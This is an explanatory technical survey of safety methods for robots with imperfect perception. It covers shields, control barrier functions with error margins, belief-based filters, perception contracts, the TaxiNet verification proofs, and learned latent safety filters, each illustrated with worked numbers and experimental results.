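A shield can only protect against what its model includes. Carr and colleagues prove that, when the goal is to avoid harm, the model may contain transitions that never happen but must not omit any that do. Sheng and colleagues' example of a robot on a slippery grid shows why. The robot moves one cell as intended 80% of the time and slides two cells 20% of the time. It is in either the second or the third cell of a row, with an obstacle in the fifth. The shield blocks a move towards the obstacle because a robot in the third cell could slide into it.

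If the designers had left sliding out of the model, the shield would have calculated that the robot would end up in the third or fourth cell, and could have allowed the move. A robot in the third cell would then have had a 20% chance of hitting the obstacle, despite a mathematical proof that it was safe. Designers can guard against such omissions by including every movement they can think of, such as a child suddenly running. But each addition makes the shield stricter, and with enough of them it can't guarantee safety from any belief.

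The sensor model can be wrong too. As in the earlier motorway example, a miss rate measured in clear weather can be far too low in fog or dust. The range of 15% to 26% doesn't cover this error, because it accounts for the small number of examples but not for changes in weather. Scarbro and Mangal accept that they can guard against such changes only as far as is feasible. A monitor that detected fog could switch to a different miss rate, if engineers had measured one.

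Repeated misses create a similar problem. Scarbro and Mangal's strictest shield lets the miss rate vary from one step to the next, but only within the estimated range of 15% to 26%. The detector misses a pedestrian in a dark coat 100% of the time, which is far outside that range. Adding a "detectable" variable, as Motro and Ghosh did, would solve this if the engineers knew that some pedestrians were undetectable and could estimate how many.

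Many learned agents do not have a list of states. A person wrote down the 16 states of TaxiNet and the 11 cells of the maze, but nobody can write down every situation on a street. An agent trained end to end may have only a latent state instead of a belief. Engineers can't look up whether that latent state still gives a hidden pedestrian a probability above zero, so they can't directly apply the theorem about supports.

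## How can a controller allow for errors in perception?

If engineers know how wrong a sensor can be, they can have the controller keep a larger distance from danger. Suppose a robot must stay at least 5 metres from people, and its distance measurements are never off by more than 2 metres. It is then safe if it keeps a measured distance of at least 7 metres. Much of the research on this approach uses control barrier functions, which suit continuous quantities such as distance and speed better than a shield's list of states does.

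A control barrier function, h, assigns a number to each state. The number is positive in safe states, zero at the limit and negative in unsafe states. For the robot, h can be the distance to the nearest person minus 5 metres. The controller limits how fast h may fall, and the limit tightens as h gets smaller:

rate of change of h ≥ −kh

Here k is a constant that the designers choose. Even if h falls as fast as the rule allows, it shrinks exponentially and never reaches zero. If k is 0.5 per second and the person is standing still, the robot may approach at 1.5 m/s from 8 metres away and at 0.5 m/s from 6 metres away, and must stop at 5 metres. If the planner's command would make the robot approach faster than this, the controller substitutes the nearest command that satisfies the rule.

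These numbers are for a robot that can change speed instantly. For a heavy robot, the controller also has to subtract the braking distance, so h = d − 5 − v²/(2a), where d is the distance to the person, v is the approach speed and a is the deceleration.

### The margin for a measurement error

The controller has to calculate h from an estimated state x̂, because it doesn't know the true state x. Suppose the estimate is never off by more than e, and h changes by at most L for each unit of error. Then

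h(x) ≥ h(x̂) − Le

If the controller keeps the estimated h at Le or above, the true h cannot be negative.

For the light robot, L is 1, because moving a person by 1 metre changes their distance from the robot by at most 1 metre. If e is 2 metres, the estimated h must be at least 2, so the measured distance must be at least 7 metres. When it is exactly 7, the true distance is between 5 and 9 metres. This margin makes the robot less useful, because it can pass between two people only if they are at least 14 metres apart, rather than 10 with perfect perception.

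Errors in speed matter for the heavy robot too. If it brakes at 1 m/s² and never exceeds 2.5 m/s, its h changes by at most 2.5 metres for each 1 m/s of error in speed. Allowing for speed errors of up to 0.5 m/s therefore adds 1.25 metres to the margin.

The bound e must hold for every estimate. If a sensor delivers ten estimates a second and 99% of them are within 2 metres, the error will exceed 2 metres about once every ten seconds. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, point out that machine-learning research usually analyses average errors, which do not provide such a bound.

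### When an error changes what a command does

A wrong estimate can also make the controller miscalculate how its next command will change h. Dean and colleagues handle this with a measurement-robust barrier function. In simplified notation, their condition is

A(x̂) + B(x̂)u − (a + b|u|) ≥ −kh(x̂)

A is the rate at which h would change without any command, u is the command, and B is the effect of each unit of command. The terms a and b are the allowance for error. Both are proportional to e, so they are zero when perception is perfect, and the ordinary rule then applies.

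For the light robot, u is the approach speed, A is zero and B is −1 everywhere, so the allowance is a = ke, or 1 m/s. At a measured distance of 8 metres, the speed limit falls from 1.5 m/s to 0.5 m/s, which is the ordinary limit at 6 metres, the closest the person could actually be.

The term b matters when the effect of a command depends on the state. Suppose the controller calculates that each unit of steering raises h by 1, but the true increase could be from 0.6 to 1.4. Then b is 0.4, and the controller counts on only 60% of the expected effect. If b were above 1, steering might lower h. No command would be reliable, so the condition could hold only where the robot would stay safe without a command.

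Engineers can use the same mathematics to work out how accurate perception needs to be in each state. In the error model that Dean and colleagues use, part of the error shrinks with the square root of the number of nearby training examples, so halving that part takes four times as many examples. They therefore recommend collecting the most data in states where the controller can tolerate the least error.

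They tested the method on a simulated Segway that had to keep its tilt within limits. A model trained on 800 camera images estimated the Segway's position and tilt. The Segway left the safe range with an ordinary barrier function but stayed inside it with the robust version, which was set for errors of up to 0.2. The largest error in the robust run was 0.201, slightly above the assumed bound, so the theorem did not strictly apply to that run. The researchers also estimated constants such as L by sampling a grid of states, which can miss the largest value.

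### Why the margin fails for a missed object

The theorem behind the robust version assumes that each measurement determines the true state uniquely. A hidden or missed person breaks this assumption, because the sensor data or the object list can be the same whether or not the person is there.

Suppose the robot has located one person, 20 metres away, to within a few centimetres, but has missed another who is 3 metres away. Its estimated h is 15 metres, but the true h is −2. The 2-metre bound doesn't help because it applies only to the positions of people the robot has detected. A margin that covered every possible miss would have to be as large as the sensor's range, and the robot would never move.

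Tests can easily hide this problem. If engineers measure position errors only for the objects a detector finds, the detector can miss one person in five and still have a small error bound.

### Barrier functions for an unknown number of objects

A controller can account for people it may have missed by working from a belief about how many there are and where they could be. A belief control barrier function is positive when the probability of harm under that belief is below a chosen limit.

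Earlier versions assumed a known, fixed number of objects. Han, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets*, remove that assumption. Their software represents the belief with thousands of particles, each a possible position and velocity that counts as a small fraction of an object. Adding up the fractions inside the danger zone gives Λ, the expected number of objects there. If the objects are independent and their number follows a Poisson distribution, the probability that the zone is empty is e^(−Λ). To keep the risk below τ, the controller needs

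Λ ≤ ln(1/(1 − τ))

The limit on Λ is 0.051 objects for a 5% risk and 0.010 for a 1% risk. A 5% chance of a pedestrian in the danger zone adds 0.05 to Λ, which is just within the limit for a 5% risk but five times the limit for a 1% risk.

Using every particle mattered in one simulation, where a robot had to keep four moving objects in view. With a 1% risk limit, the robot never lost sight of one in 100 runs. It failed in 49 runs when it used only the average position of each object, and in 31 when it used only the most likely position.

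They also tested obstacle avoidance in three settings, with 100 runs in each. The comparison method used the latest depth measurements and treated every obstacle as stationary.

| Setting | Collisions, belief method (5% risk) | Collisions, comparison | Time to goal, belief method | Time to goal, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed and moving obstacles | 1% | 19% | 4.5 s | 3.5 s |
| Cylinders heading for the robot | 0% | 24% | 4.1 s | 2.4 s |
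| L-shaped obstacle approaching a robot that tries to hold its position | 0% | 64% | – | – |

Much of the improvement probably came from predicting how the obstacles would move, which a simpler method could also do. The controller also worked on an underwater robot in a test tank, where it overrode an operator who was steering towards obstacles.

The simulated robot in the obstacle tests could see in every direction, so these results are little evidence of how the method handles objects that emerge from behind something. Han and colleagues acknowledge that such an object may already be in the danger zone when the robot first detects it, too late for any command to compensate. They reserve some of the allowed risk for sudden changes in the belief. If the total limit is 5% and four percentage points are reserved, Λ can jump by about 0.04 without breaking the limit. A person who steps out inside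 the danger zone would raise Λ by about 1 once the software assigns the detection near-certain probability. The reserve therefore covers small corrections to the belief but not a pedestrian appearing from behind a van. To account for that pedestrian, the belief has to include them before they come into view, as it does in the occlusion-aware planners described earlier.

### Reaching a goal and staying safe over time

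In some tasks the robot is also unsure of its own position. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026) divides the work among three controllers. One steers the robot toward the goal, another gathers information to reduce the robot's uncertainty, and a belief barrier function corrects any command that is too risky.

To decide whether a command is too risky, the software records the lowest value of h that each particle has had since the last measurement. It ranks the particles by this value and requires the safest 99%, for example, to satisfy a barrier condition. With 8,000 particles, it protects 7,921 and may let the other 79 enter the forbidden area. By a conformal argument, which bounds an error rate from a ranked sample, the robot then has at least a 99% chance of staying safe until the next measurement.

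The researchers ran two tasks 100 times each in simulation. In both, the robot had to move away from the goal to find out where it was. The table shows how often it reached the goal without entering the forbidden area.

| Controller | One-dimensional task | Two-dimensional task |
|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 99% | 95% |
| Without the barrier function | 3% | 40% |
| Without information gathering | 51% | 5% |
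| Best standard planner | 56% | 0% |

The standard planners limited expected cost rather than the probability of harm, so they were solving a slightly different problem. In the two-dimensional task, they almost always stayed safe but never reached the goal. The full system also guided a real platform that floated on air bearings and could locate itself only by bumping into walls.

The safety guarantee has three main assumptions. The particles must be independent samples from the correct belief, which is only approximately true for any finite number of particles. The barrier function must work when the state is known. A new measurement must never turn a safe belief into an unsafe one, so the guarantee does not cover a pedestrian who suddenly appears.

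Even under these assumptions, the guarantee weakens with every measurement, as the shields' guarantee did with every step. At five measurements a second and a 1% risk between measurements, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for ten seconds is about 61%. In a simulated version of the wall-bumping task, the robot would not move unless the researchers accepted a 10% risk between measurements. That lowered the guarantee for a ten-second run to 0.5%, although the robot stayed safe in 87% to 97% of runs. The evidence that the system is much safer than its guarantee suggests therefore comes from the simulations, not the theorem.

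A longer guarantee requires a lower risk per interval, which takes more particles. A 99% guarantee needs about 5,000 particles for ten seconds and about 1.8 million for an hour. Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025) note in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* that if random disturbances have no maximum size, the system will eventually leave the safe states with probability 1, so any guarantee has to specify a duration.

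The approximations that make these controllers fast enough can also weaken their guarantees. In *Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty*, Enwerem, Baras and Belta (2026) simulated a robot arm inserting an object into a partly filled slot whose exact position was uncertain. Their controller limited the average of the worst outcomes, the CVaR measure introduced earlier. It succeeded in 82% of runs without any contact violations, compared with 55% for a version that gave little weight to rare bad outcomes. However, they state that the version they ran, which samples possible futures, does not guarantee that the safety limit holds.

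### Perception contracts

The methods so far build a controller around a known error or belief. Engineers who already have a controller can instead check whether it will stay safe with its perception system. The perception network has no precise specification, so they replace it with a perception contract, a simpler description of the outputs it might produce. They then verify the whole loop of perception, control and motion.

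For each true state x, the contract M(x) is a set of possible outputs. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) gives two conditions that together imply the real system is safe. The real network's output must always lie in the set, in every environment the contract covers. The system must also stay safe whichever output from the set it receives.

Suppose an aircraft is p metres from the centreline of a runway that extends 10 metres to each side. Each second, its controller removes 30% of the offset that the network reports. If the contract says that the network is never off by more than 1.5 metres, the next offset is at most

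0.7|p| + 0.3 × 1.5

An aircraft that starts at the edge is at most 7.45 metres from the centreline after one second. This limit keeps shrinking towards 1.5 metres, and an aircraft within 1.5 metres of the centreline stays within that distance.

A contract can require accuracy only where the controller needs it. It can be much looser at the edge of the runway, where the error could be as large as 10 metres without the aircraft leaving the runway. The network then only has to recognise which side of the centreline the aircraft is on.

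*Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), which applies the method to automatic landing, addresses an apparent circularity. To write the contract, engineers need to know which states the aircraft can reach, but those states depend on how the network behaves. The paper proposes starting with a very rough overestimate of the reachable states, which can still be enough to prove a much stronger result.

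Showing that the real network satisfies the contract is harder. Its output can depend on the direction of the light, lens flare and other conditions, and engineers can test only some of them. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) observes that contracts assume a bound on the network's accuracy. It proposes verifying the system with ranges of error probabilities and then validating the result where the system will operate.

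Two other methods use error bounds, and both depend on those bounds being correct. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) learns to predict how wrong each perception output could be, so the controller can adjust its margin as it goes. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) checks whether an existing controller stays safe under every error within a given bound, and reports tighter guarantees than earlier tools that track sets of states.

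### What researchers proved about TaxiNet

TaxiNet, the runway-following network from the shielding experiments, is a standard test for such proofs. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), TaxiNet uses a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline. A hand-written controller then chooses the steering angle. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

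In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Katz, Corso and colleagues proved a weaker property for a small network of this kind. It was difficult to define every image the camera might produce, so they trained a second network, called a generator, to draw a runway image from four numbers: the aircraft's position, its heading, and two that account for other variation, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible. They joined the generator to TaxiNet so that verification software had to consider ranges of only four inputs instead of every possible image.

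The proof divides the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, the software calculates the smallest and largest steering angle that any generated image could cause, and uses these to work out which cells the aircraft could enter next. It marks every cell off the runway as unsafe, then keeps marking cells that could lead to an unsafe one until there are none left to mark. The remaining cells are safe. A marked cell may also be safe, because the software overestimates where the aircraft could go.

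Katz and colleagues proved that an aircraft stays on the runway if it starts anywhere on it with a reasonably small heading error. If it starts within 10 degrees of the runway's direction, it moves to an area near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

This result is compatible with the shielding experiments, in which the aircraft often left its limits, because those experiments used a coarse 16-state model with random perception errors, whereas the proof covers only images that the generator can produce. The generator learned from 10,000 simulated images of one 200-metre stretch of runway, and the researchers left other weather and times of day to future work. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), they also reduced the images from 200 × 360 pixels in colour to 8 × 16 in grey, which cut each image from 216,000 numbers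 to 128.

To check the generator, Katz and colleagues measured how far each training image was from the closest image it could produce. Most were close, but a small change in an image can sometimes cause a large change in a network's output. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) had earlier tested the same controller in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* and found sequences of small image disturbances that made it fail. The proof does not rule out these failures, because the generator does not produce such disturbances.

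*SAVER* (2024) describes a test with random noise added to every pixel. The aircraft started 5 metres off the centreline and taxied for 100 metres, which takes 20 seconds. Over that distance, the software could not achieve a 90% probability of bringing the aircraft within 1 metre of the centreline.

### What newer work has added

One improvement is to model errors separately for different conditions. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) divides Boeing's images into bright and dark ones and models TaxiNet's errors separately for each group. It can then analyse a journey that passes from one condition to the other. A single average error rate could hide poor performance in the dark.

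Researchers have also improved the models used in place of the camera. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) argues that a generated image needs to match the real one only in the features that affect the controller. This addresses the weakness of comparing pixels, but the model may need retraining whenever the controller changes.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) replaces the generator's unexplained numbers with physical quantities such as lighting. An engineer can then see what range of lighting a proof covers, which makes the proof much more useful for deciding when the system may operate. The paper's model reproduced unseen images more accurately than the older generators, including the one for taxiing, despite having up to 130 times fewer parameters.

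They tested their verification method on an emergency-braking task. The best earlier tool had left 38% of the possible starting states unresolved, and the new method resolved all of them. On a colour version that nobody had verified before, it resolved more than 80%. The resolved states include regions where the software found a failure, so not all of them are safe. As with TaxiNet, the results apply to a real car only as far as the image model is accurate.

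They did not repeat the taxiing proof with the new model. In November 2026, a taxiing network with the same four inputs was still a benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), a contest between verification tools.

None of the taxiing proofs covers a vehicle parked on the runway, because the verified state contains only the aircraft's position and heading, and the generator learned from images of a clear runway. An aircraft could follow the centreline as proved and still hit the vehicle.

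## Do learned world models keep the information that safety needs?

The TaxiNet proofs left out parked vehicles because the state that engineers had chosen could not represent them. Some robots plan with a world model that learns its own state from camera images, so nobody has to list the relevant quantities in advance. A latent safety filter uses such a model to predict which actions will end badly and overrides them. It can guard against harms that are hard to write as equations, such as spilling sweets from an open bag. But the learned state may lack information needed for safety, either because the sensors never captured it or because training discarded it.

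### How the filter decides

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built their filter on the kind of latent world model described at the start. Its encoder produces a latent state z, and its dynamics model predicts the next latent state, z′, after an action a. The filter adds two learned parts:

- A failure classifier gives each latent state a score r, which is positive if the state looks safe and negative if it looks like a failure. It learns from images labelled safe or unsafe.
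- A safety value, Q(z, a), estimates how close the robot will come to failure if it takes action a now and then does its best to stay safe.

The safety value follows the rule

Q(z, a) = min(r, max Q(z′, a′))

The maximum is over the possible next actions a′. Because of the minimum, Q measures the worst moment along the way, so a good ending cannot cancel out a spill in the middle.

Suppose a robot is holding an open bag and the classifier gives the current state a score of 1. If the robot lifts slowly, the lowest score it has to pass through later is 0.6, so Q is 0.6. If it lifts sharply, the next image still looks safe because nothing has fallen out yet, but every way of continuing leads to a spill with a score of −0.7, so Q is −0.7. With a threshold of 0.3, the filter allows the slow lift and blocks the sharp one. It replaces any blocked action with a fallback, the action with the highest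 Q.

The classifier alone would detect failures too late. In one simulated run, a robot arm knocked two blocks hard enough to topple them. The safety value turned negative at step 14, as the blocks began to tip, but the classifier didn't detect the failure until step 28, when they had fallen.

Each latent state in the bag experiment contained 98,304 numbers, so the researchers could not calculate Q exactly for every state. They approximated it with reinforcement learning inside the world model. The robot therefore practised on predicted spills, although the world model needed some real spills to learn from.

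### What the first filters achieved

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the camera-based filter on a simulated driving task simple enough to solve exactly. The filter kept the car safe from 240 of 250 starting positions where a collision was avoidable. A filter given the car's true position kept it safe from 246.

In a harder simulation, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. The filter reduced failures from 36% to 20% of 50 runs and raised successes from 64% to 80%. A competing filter, which learned to estimate the risk of a future failure, failed at a similar rate, 22%, at its stricter setting but left the task unfinished in 70% of runs.

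The researchers then tested a real arm with an open bag of Skittles. They deliberately trained a careless policy on demonstrations in which the bag was sealed inside, so lifting it by the wrong end did no harm. With an open bag, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. The filter reduced that to 4 runs, in 3 of which only one sweet fell out. The filter did not hinder a careful policy, which dropped one sweet in 15 runs with or without it.

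The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth. It failed to prevent spills from M&M's bags, which are stiffer. The researchers suspect that the encoder represented the new bags as similar to the originals, but the dynamics model had learned the motion of only one kind of bag.

According to the paper, even a perfectly computed filter would guarantee only that the robot does its best to avoid failure "in its representation of the world". In practice the filter has no formal guarantee, because the world model, the classifier and the safety value can each be wrong. In the driving task, one world model was trained without any right turns, so the filter treated failure as unavoidable wherever only a right turn could save the car. This made the filter too cautious, but missing information can also make a filter dangerous.

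### When the sensors do not reveal the hazard

Kim and colleagues distinguish two ways a world model can lack safety information. In an estimation gap, the observations do not show whether the robot is in danger now. In a prediction gap, the observations show a failure once it happens but do not let the model predict it.

In an experiment on estimation gaps, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and the filter had to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. An ordinary camera can show that the wax has melted but cannot measure its temperature, and melted wax may be well below the limit or already above it. In 20 trials, a filter with both an ordinary and an infrared camera lifted the pan every time. A filter with only the ordinary camera failed to lift it in 17 trials, or 85%.

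They studied prediction gaps with the opaque bottle of rice described at the start. An ordinary camera could recognise the failure in 99% of test cases once rice had spilled, but before that, a full bottle looked the same as an empty one (perceptual aliasing). The filter, which was simpler than the one for wax, ran the planned actions through the world model and checked the highest predicted probability of a spill.

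In a test of the predictions alone, the robot poured from a full bottle 50 times with the filter's interventions turned off. For over half of the action sequences that caused a spill, the camera-only model had predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor made this mistake for only one sequence.

The missing information only partly explains these low probabilities. Half of the training recordings used an empty bottle, so a well-calibrated model with only a camera should predict about a 50% chance of a spill when the bottle tilts far enough. A figure below 20% suggests that the model was also overconfident. Adjusting the filter's threshold can compensate for this, but only by blocking many harmless pours too, as the earlier results with the empty bottle showed.

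### Why the filter left the pan on the hotplate

The camera-only filter in the wax experiment often intervened early enough. On average, it intervened when the wax was at roughly 69°C, judging by the brightness of the infrared images. The problem was that its fallback action was usually to leave the pan where it was.

The world model's predictions help to explain this. Over 16 steps, the camera-only model wrongly predicted danger in 15% of test cases, compared with 0.4% for the model with infrared. In one example, the camera-only model predicted that lifting the pan would overheat the wax. A fallback has to pick the safest action, but if lifting looks as dangerous as staying, either action may have the highest Q.

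A simulation by the same researchers shows how a filter can learn to select the dangerous action. A vehicle heats up inside a hot region and cools down outside it. The ordinary camera shows burn marks only after an overheated vehicle has left. The filter trained on these images kept the vehicle inside the region, where it overheated, while a filter with infrared drove it out in time.

The rule for Q explains the first result. Suppose the classifier gives a score of 1 to any vehicle without visible burns and −1 to a burnt one. Staying then has a Q of 1, because no burn will ever appear. If half the vehicles that look like this one are already too hot, leaving has an average Q of about 0. The filter has learned to avoid images of failure rather than failure itself, so it chooses to stay and would also stop a driver who tried to leave.

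Remembering how long the vehicle had been inside would not have solved the problem in training, because each run began with a random amount of heat. But a kitchen robot that put the pan on the hotplate itself could estimate the temperature from the time elapsed.

### Training with a sensor that the robot will not have

Infrared cameras cost money, so a developer may have one in the laboratory but not on every robot. Kim and colleagues therefore trained a third world model that took only ordinary images as input but reconstructed the matching infrared images as well. At run time, the robot used only the ordinary camera.

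With this model, the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but it intervened earlier and less consistently than the filter with a working infrared camera. The average temperature at intervention, converted from image brightness, was about 67°C, compared with 71°C with the camera, and it varied almost three times as much from trial to trial. The robot still could not tell when it needed to respond to overheating, although it had learned how.

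This makes sense because the two lessons require different information. Lifting a pan off a hotplate cools it whatever its temperature, so the model can learn this from past recordings. But the model has to get the pan's temperature at any given moment from its current observations, and training can't help if the image doesn't contain it.

The 20 successes were also easier to achieve than they sound. Lifting the pan is always safe, so a robot that lifted it immediately in every trial would also have scored 100%. The method is likely to help less when the right response depends on the hidden quantity. If a cook had to add cold water to hot wax but not to cool wax, they would need to know whether the wax was hot as well as what water does to it.

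### Privileged information in reinforcement learning

Researchers call information that an agent has only during training "privileged". Simulators can provide plenty of it, such as the exact position of every obstacle. *PIGDreamer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to train agents that must reach goals with few safety violations, using only a camera when deployed.

The method trains two world models side by side, one on camera images and one on the simulator's true state. The true state improves the predictions of rewards and safety costs, informs the critics that estimate the long-term results of each action, and shapes the latent state of the camera model. The agent always acts on the camera model's latent state, so developers can remove everything else after training.

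Huang and colleagues compared this agent on the Guard benchmark with SafeDreamer, a similar agent trained without privileged information. There, the extra information made the agent much better at its task but no safer. Averaged over three tasks, its reward was 10.68, compared with SafeDreamer's 4.52, and its safety cost was 4.59, slightly above SafeDreamer's 4.24. Training took 28% longer.

On a second benchmark, the PIGDreamer paper tests a more obvious approach, in which a camera-only agent copies a teacher that has privileged information. Over five tasks, the copying agent had an average safety cost of 6.9, compared with 1.3 for PIGDreamer. When the teacher steers around a hidden obstacle, a student that cannot detect the obstacle has no way of knowing when to do the same. These figures need some caution, because another table in the paper gives PIGDreamer much higher costs on some of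 the same tasks, including 12.5 instead of 2.0 on one that involves pressing buttons.

Another comparison suggests that the representation matters most. Most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers kept the privileged critics but stopped using the true state to shape the camera model's latent state. Better estimates of risk during training do little to help an agent whose latent state doesn't reflect them.

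Huang and colleagues also argue from a theorem that agents without privileged information underestimate risk. The theorem shows that an agent that knows the true state can expect at least as high a total reward as one that has only a belief. The proof treats safety costs as rewards that the agent maximises. For an agent that tries to avoid harm, the inequality reverses, and the agent that knows the true state can expect a total cost no higher than the other's.

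In the burning building described earlier, for example, assuming that the robot knows which wing it is in would make its risk look too low. PIGDreamer avoids this error because its critics evaluate actions that the agent chose using camera images.

### Why a latent state that suits the task can omit the hazard

In the cases so far, the run-time observations lacked the information the agent needed. A world model can also discard information about a hazard that its camera records clearly, because it is trained to optimize for other things.

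An encoder has to distinguish two situations only if doing so improves its training score. A model trained to reproduce images can omit small objects with little effect on its score. A distant pedestrian who covers 4 of the 4,096 pixels in a 64-by-64 image makes up only about 0.1% of what the model must reproduce. A model trained to predict its own next latent state can sometimes improve its score by dropping whatever is hard to predict. And if the best action for the task is the same whether or not a hazard is present, training on the task alone does not push the encoder to record the hazard.

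*Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) gives an exact example. A cart balances a pole on a track that extends 2 metres to either side of the centre. To keep the pole upright, the controller needs only the pole's angle and how fast it is changing. A latent state with only these two numbers is therefore enough for balancing and, given the force on the cart, predicts the pole's motion perfectly. But it omits the cart's position, which determines whether the cart runs off the track.

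In two simulated runs, the pole started at the same angle. In the first, the cart started at rest in the centre of the track. In the second, it started 1.5 metres to one side, moving outwards at 0.5 m/s. The latent states and the controller's commands were identical throughout, yet the first cart left one end of the track after 9.0 seconds and the second left the opposite end after 1.8 seconds.

No filter or monitor that uses only the latent states and commands could have distinguished these runs, no matter how long its memory. Checking the world model's predictions would not have helped either, because they were correct. The only remedy is to change what information the encoder keeps.

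In a second experiment, the same researchers trained 60 small encoders for the cart, half of them with an extra requirement that the cart's position be recoverable from the latent state. The requirement cut the typical error in the recovered position from 14 centimetres to 0.6, and both groups imitated an expert controller equally well. The encoders that kept the position had slightly higher prediction error on average, so a developer who chose the encoder with the best predictions could easily have picked one that was worse for safety. All the encoders received the true physical state as input, which is much easier than learning from images.

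### A visible block that the planner ignored

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) reports the same problem in an image-based world model. A planner pushed a ball through a simulated maze where a block appeared in a random place. The camera could see the block, and the filter was supposed to brake before the ball hit the block or a wall.

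The experiment used 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. It tested three filters. The first used the latent state of an ordinary world model, the second used the latent state of a world model trained partly on safety labels, and the third used a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. Each filter had its threshold set to accept about 2% of all dangerous pushes.

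| Source of the filter's latent state | Scene pairs distinguished | Dangerous pushes towards the block accepted | Safe pushes refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world model | 0% | 15% | 30% | 39% |
| World model with safety labels | 10% | 12% | 32% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 86% | 3% | 16% | 72% |

The ordinary world model kept almost no information about the block, and its latent states for the two scenes in a pair were nearly identical. Its filter still met the overall error target of 2%, because most dangerous pushes involved walls, and the ball's position was enough to predict those. A filter can therefore have a low average error rate even if it barely detects one type of hazard.

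With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did with no filter. Collisions with the block fell from 11% of runs to 1%, and collisions with walls fell from 37% to 6%. The other two filters allowed fewer wall collisions, but mainly because they stopped the ball so often that it seldom reached the goal.

Adding safety labels to the world model's own training helped surprisingly little. The reported results cover only one weighting of those labels, so a heavier one might work better. The experiments also used only one maze and one type of world model.

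A separate encoder can recover only what the observation contains, so it would not have helped the robot with the wax. It also learns to keep information only about hazards that appear in the labelled examples. For the cart, the designers had to specify that position should be preserved. Both solutions require somebody to think of the hazard first, which is some of the work that learning a state was supposed to avoid.

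### Filters that avoid what the model does not know

A filter can also fail because the robot enters a situation that its world model never learned about. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows this with a simulated car whose training data never included one of two forbidden areas. The world model predicted that a car driving into that area would jump to a safe place elsewhere. A filter that relied on this prediction would have let the car continue.

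Their solution applies the disagreement check described earlier to several networks that predict the next latent state. The filter treats strong disagreement as a failure in its own right:

r̃ = min(r, κ(ε − u))

Here u is the disagreement, ε is the highest level the designers accept, and κ sets how heavily any disagreement above ε counts. The new score r̃ is negative if the classifier detects a failure or if the networks disagree by more than ε. The filter calculates Q from r̃ instead of r, so it steers away early from places where the model's predictions are unreliable.

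Seo and colleagues tested this in a simulation where an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without the top one falling off. The table gives results from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Plain latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Filter using disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
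| Filter using total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The filter that used disagreement cut failures by a third compared with the plain filter, but it overrode the robot about five times as often. Most of the failures it prevented became unfinished attempts rather than successes. This is a good trade for a robot at a table, which can try again. The new filter also prevented more failures than the plain one in tests with a real arm playing Jenga, which replayed 50 sequences that had made the tower collapse.

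The last row shows why the researchers separate two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data, and aleatoric uncertainty comes from outcomes that vary even when the model has plenty of data. They isolate the epistemic part by subtracting the average uncertainty of the individual networks from the uncertainty of their combined predictions.

Suppose two networks are certain that a bottle will spill and two are certain that it won't. Their combined prediction is a 50% chance of spilling, which is one bit of uncertainty. Each network alone has none, so the disagreement is one bit. If all four networks instead predict a 50% chance, the combined and individual uncertainties are both one bit, so the disagreement is zero.

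The robot with the opaque bottle is an example of the second case. Its world model had hundreds of examples of full and empty bottles, so more data of the same kind would not make the networks disagree. The method ignores this uncertainty by design, as Seo and colleagues acknowledge. They also warn that a prediction can be wrong even in familiar situations. Measuring disagreement therefore guards against unfamiliar hazards but does little about familiar ones that the sensors cannot detect.

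### Planning for the unlucky outcome

Averaging over possible futures can also lead a filter to allow a risky pour from the bottle. If a world model predicts several outcomes for an action, Nakamura and colleagues' filter uses their average safety value. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a spill, with a value of −1, and a 90% chance of no spill, with a value of 1. The average is 0.8, well above a threshold of 0.3, so the filter allows the pour. A filter that used the worst outcome would block it.

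*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) takes this more cautious approach by adding harmful disturbances to the model's predictions. When a simulated robot poured blocks, an ordinary latent safety filter relied on an optimistic prediction and intervened too late. Planning for bad outcomes would help with the rice only if the world model still included a full bottle among the possibilities.

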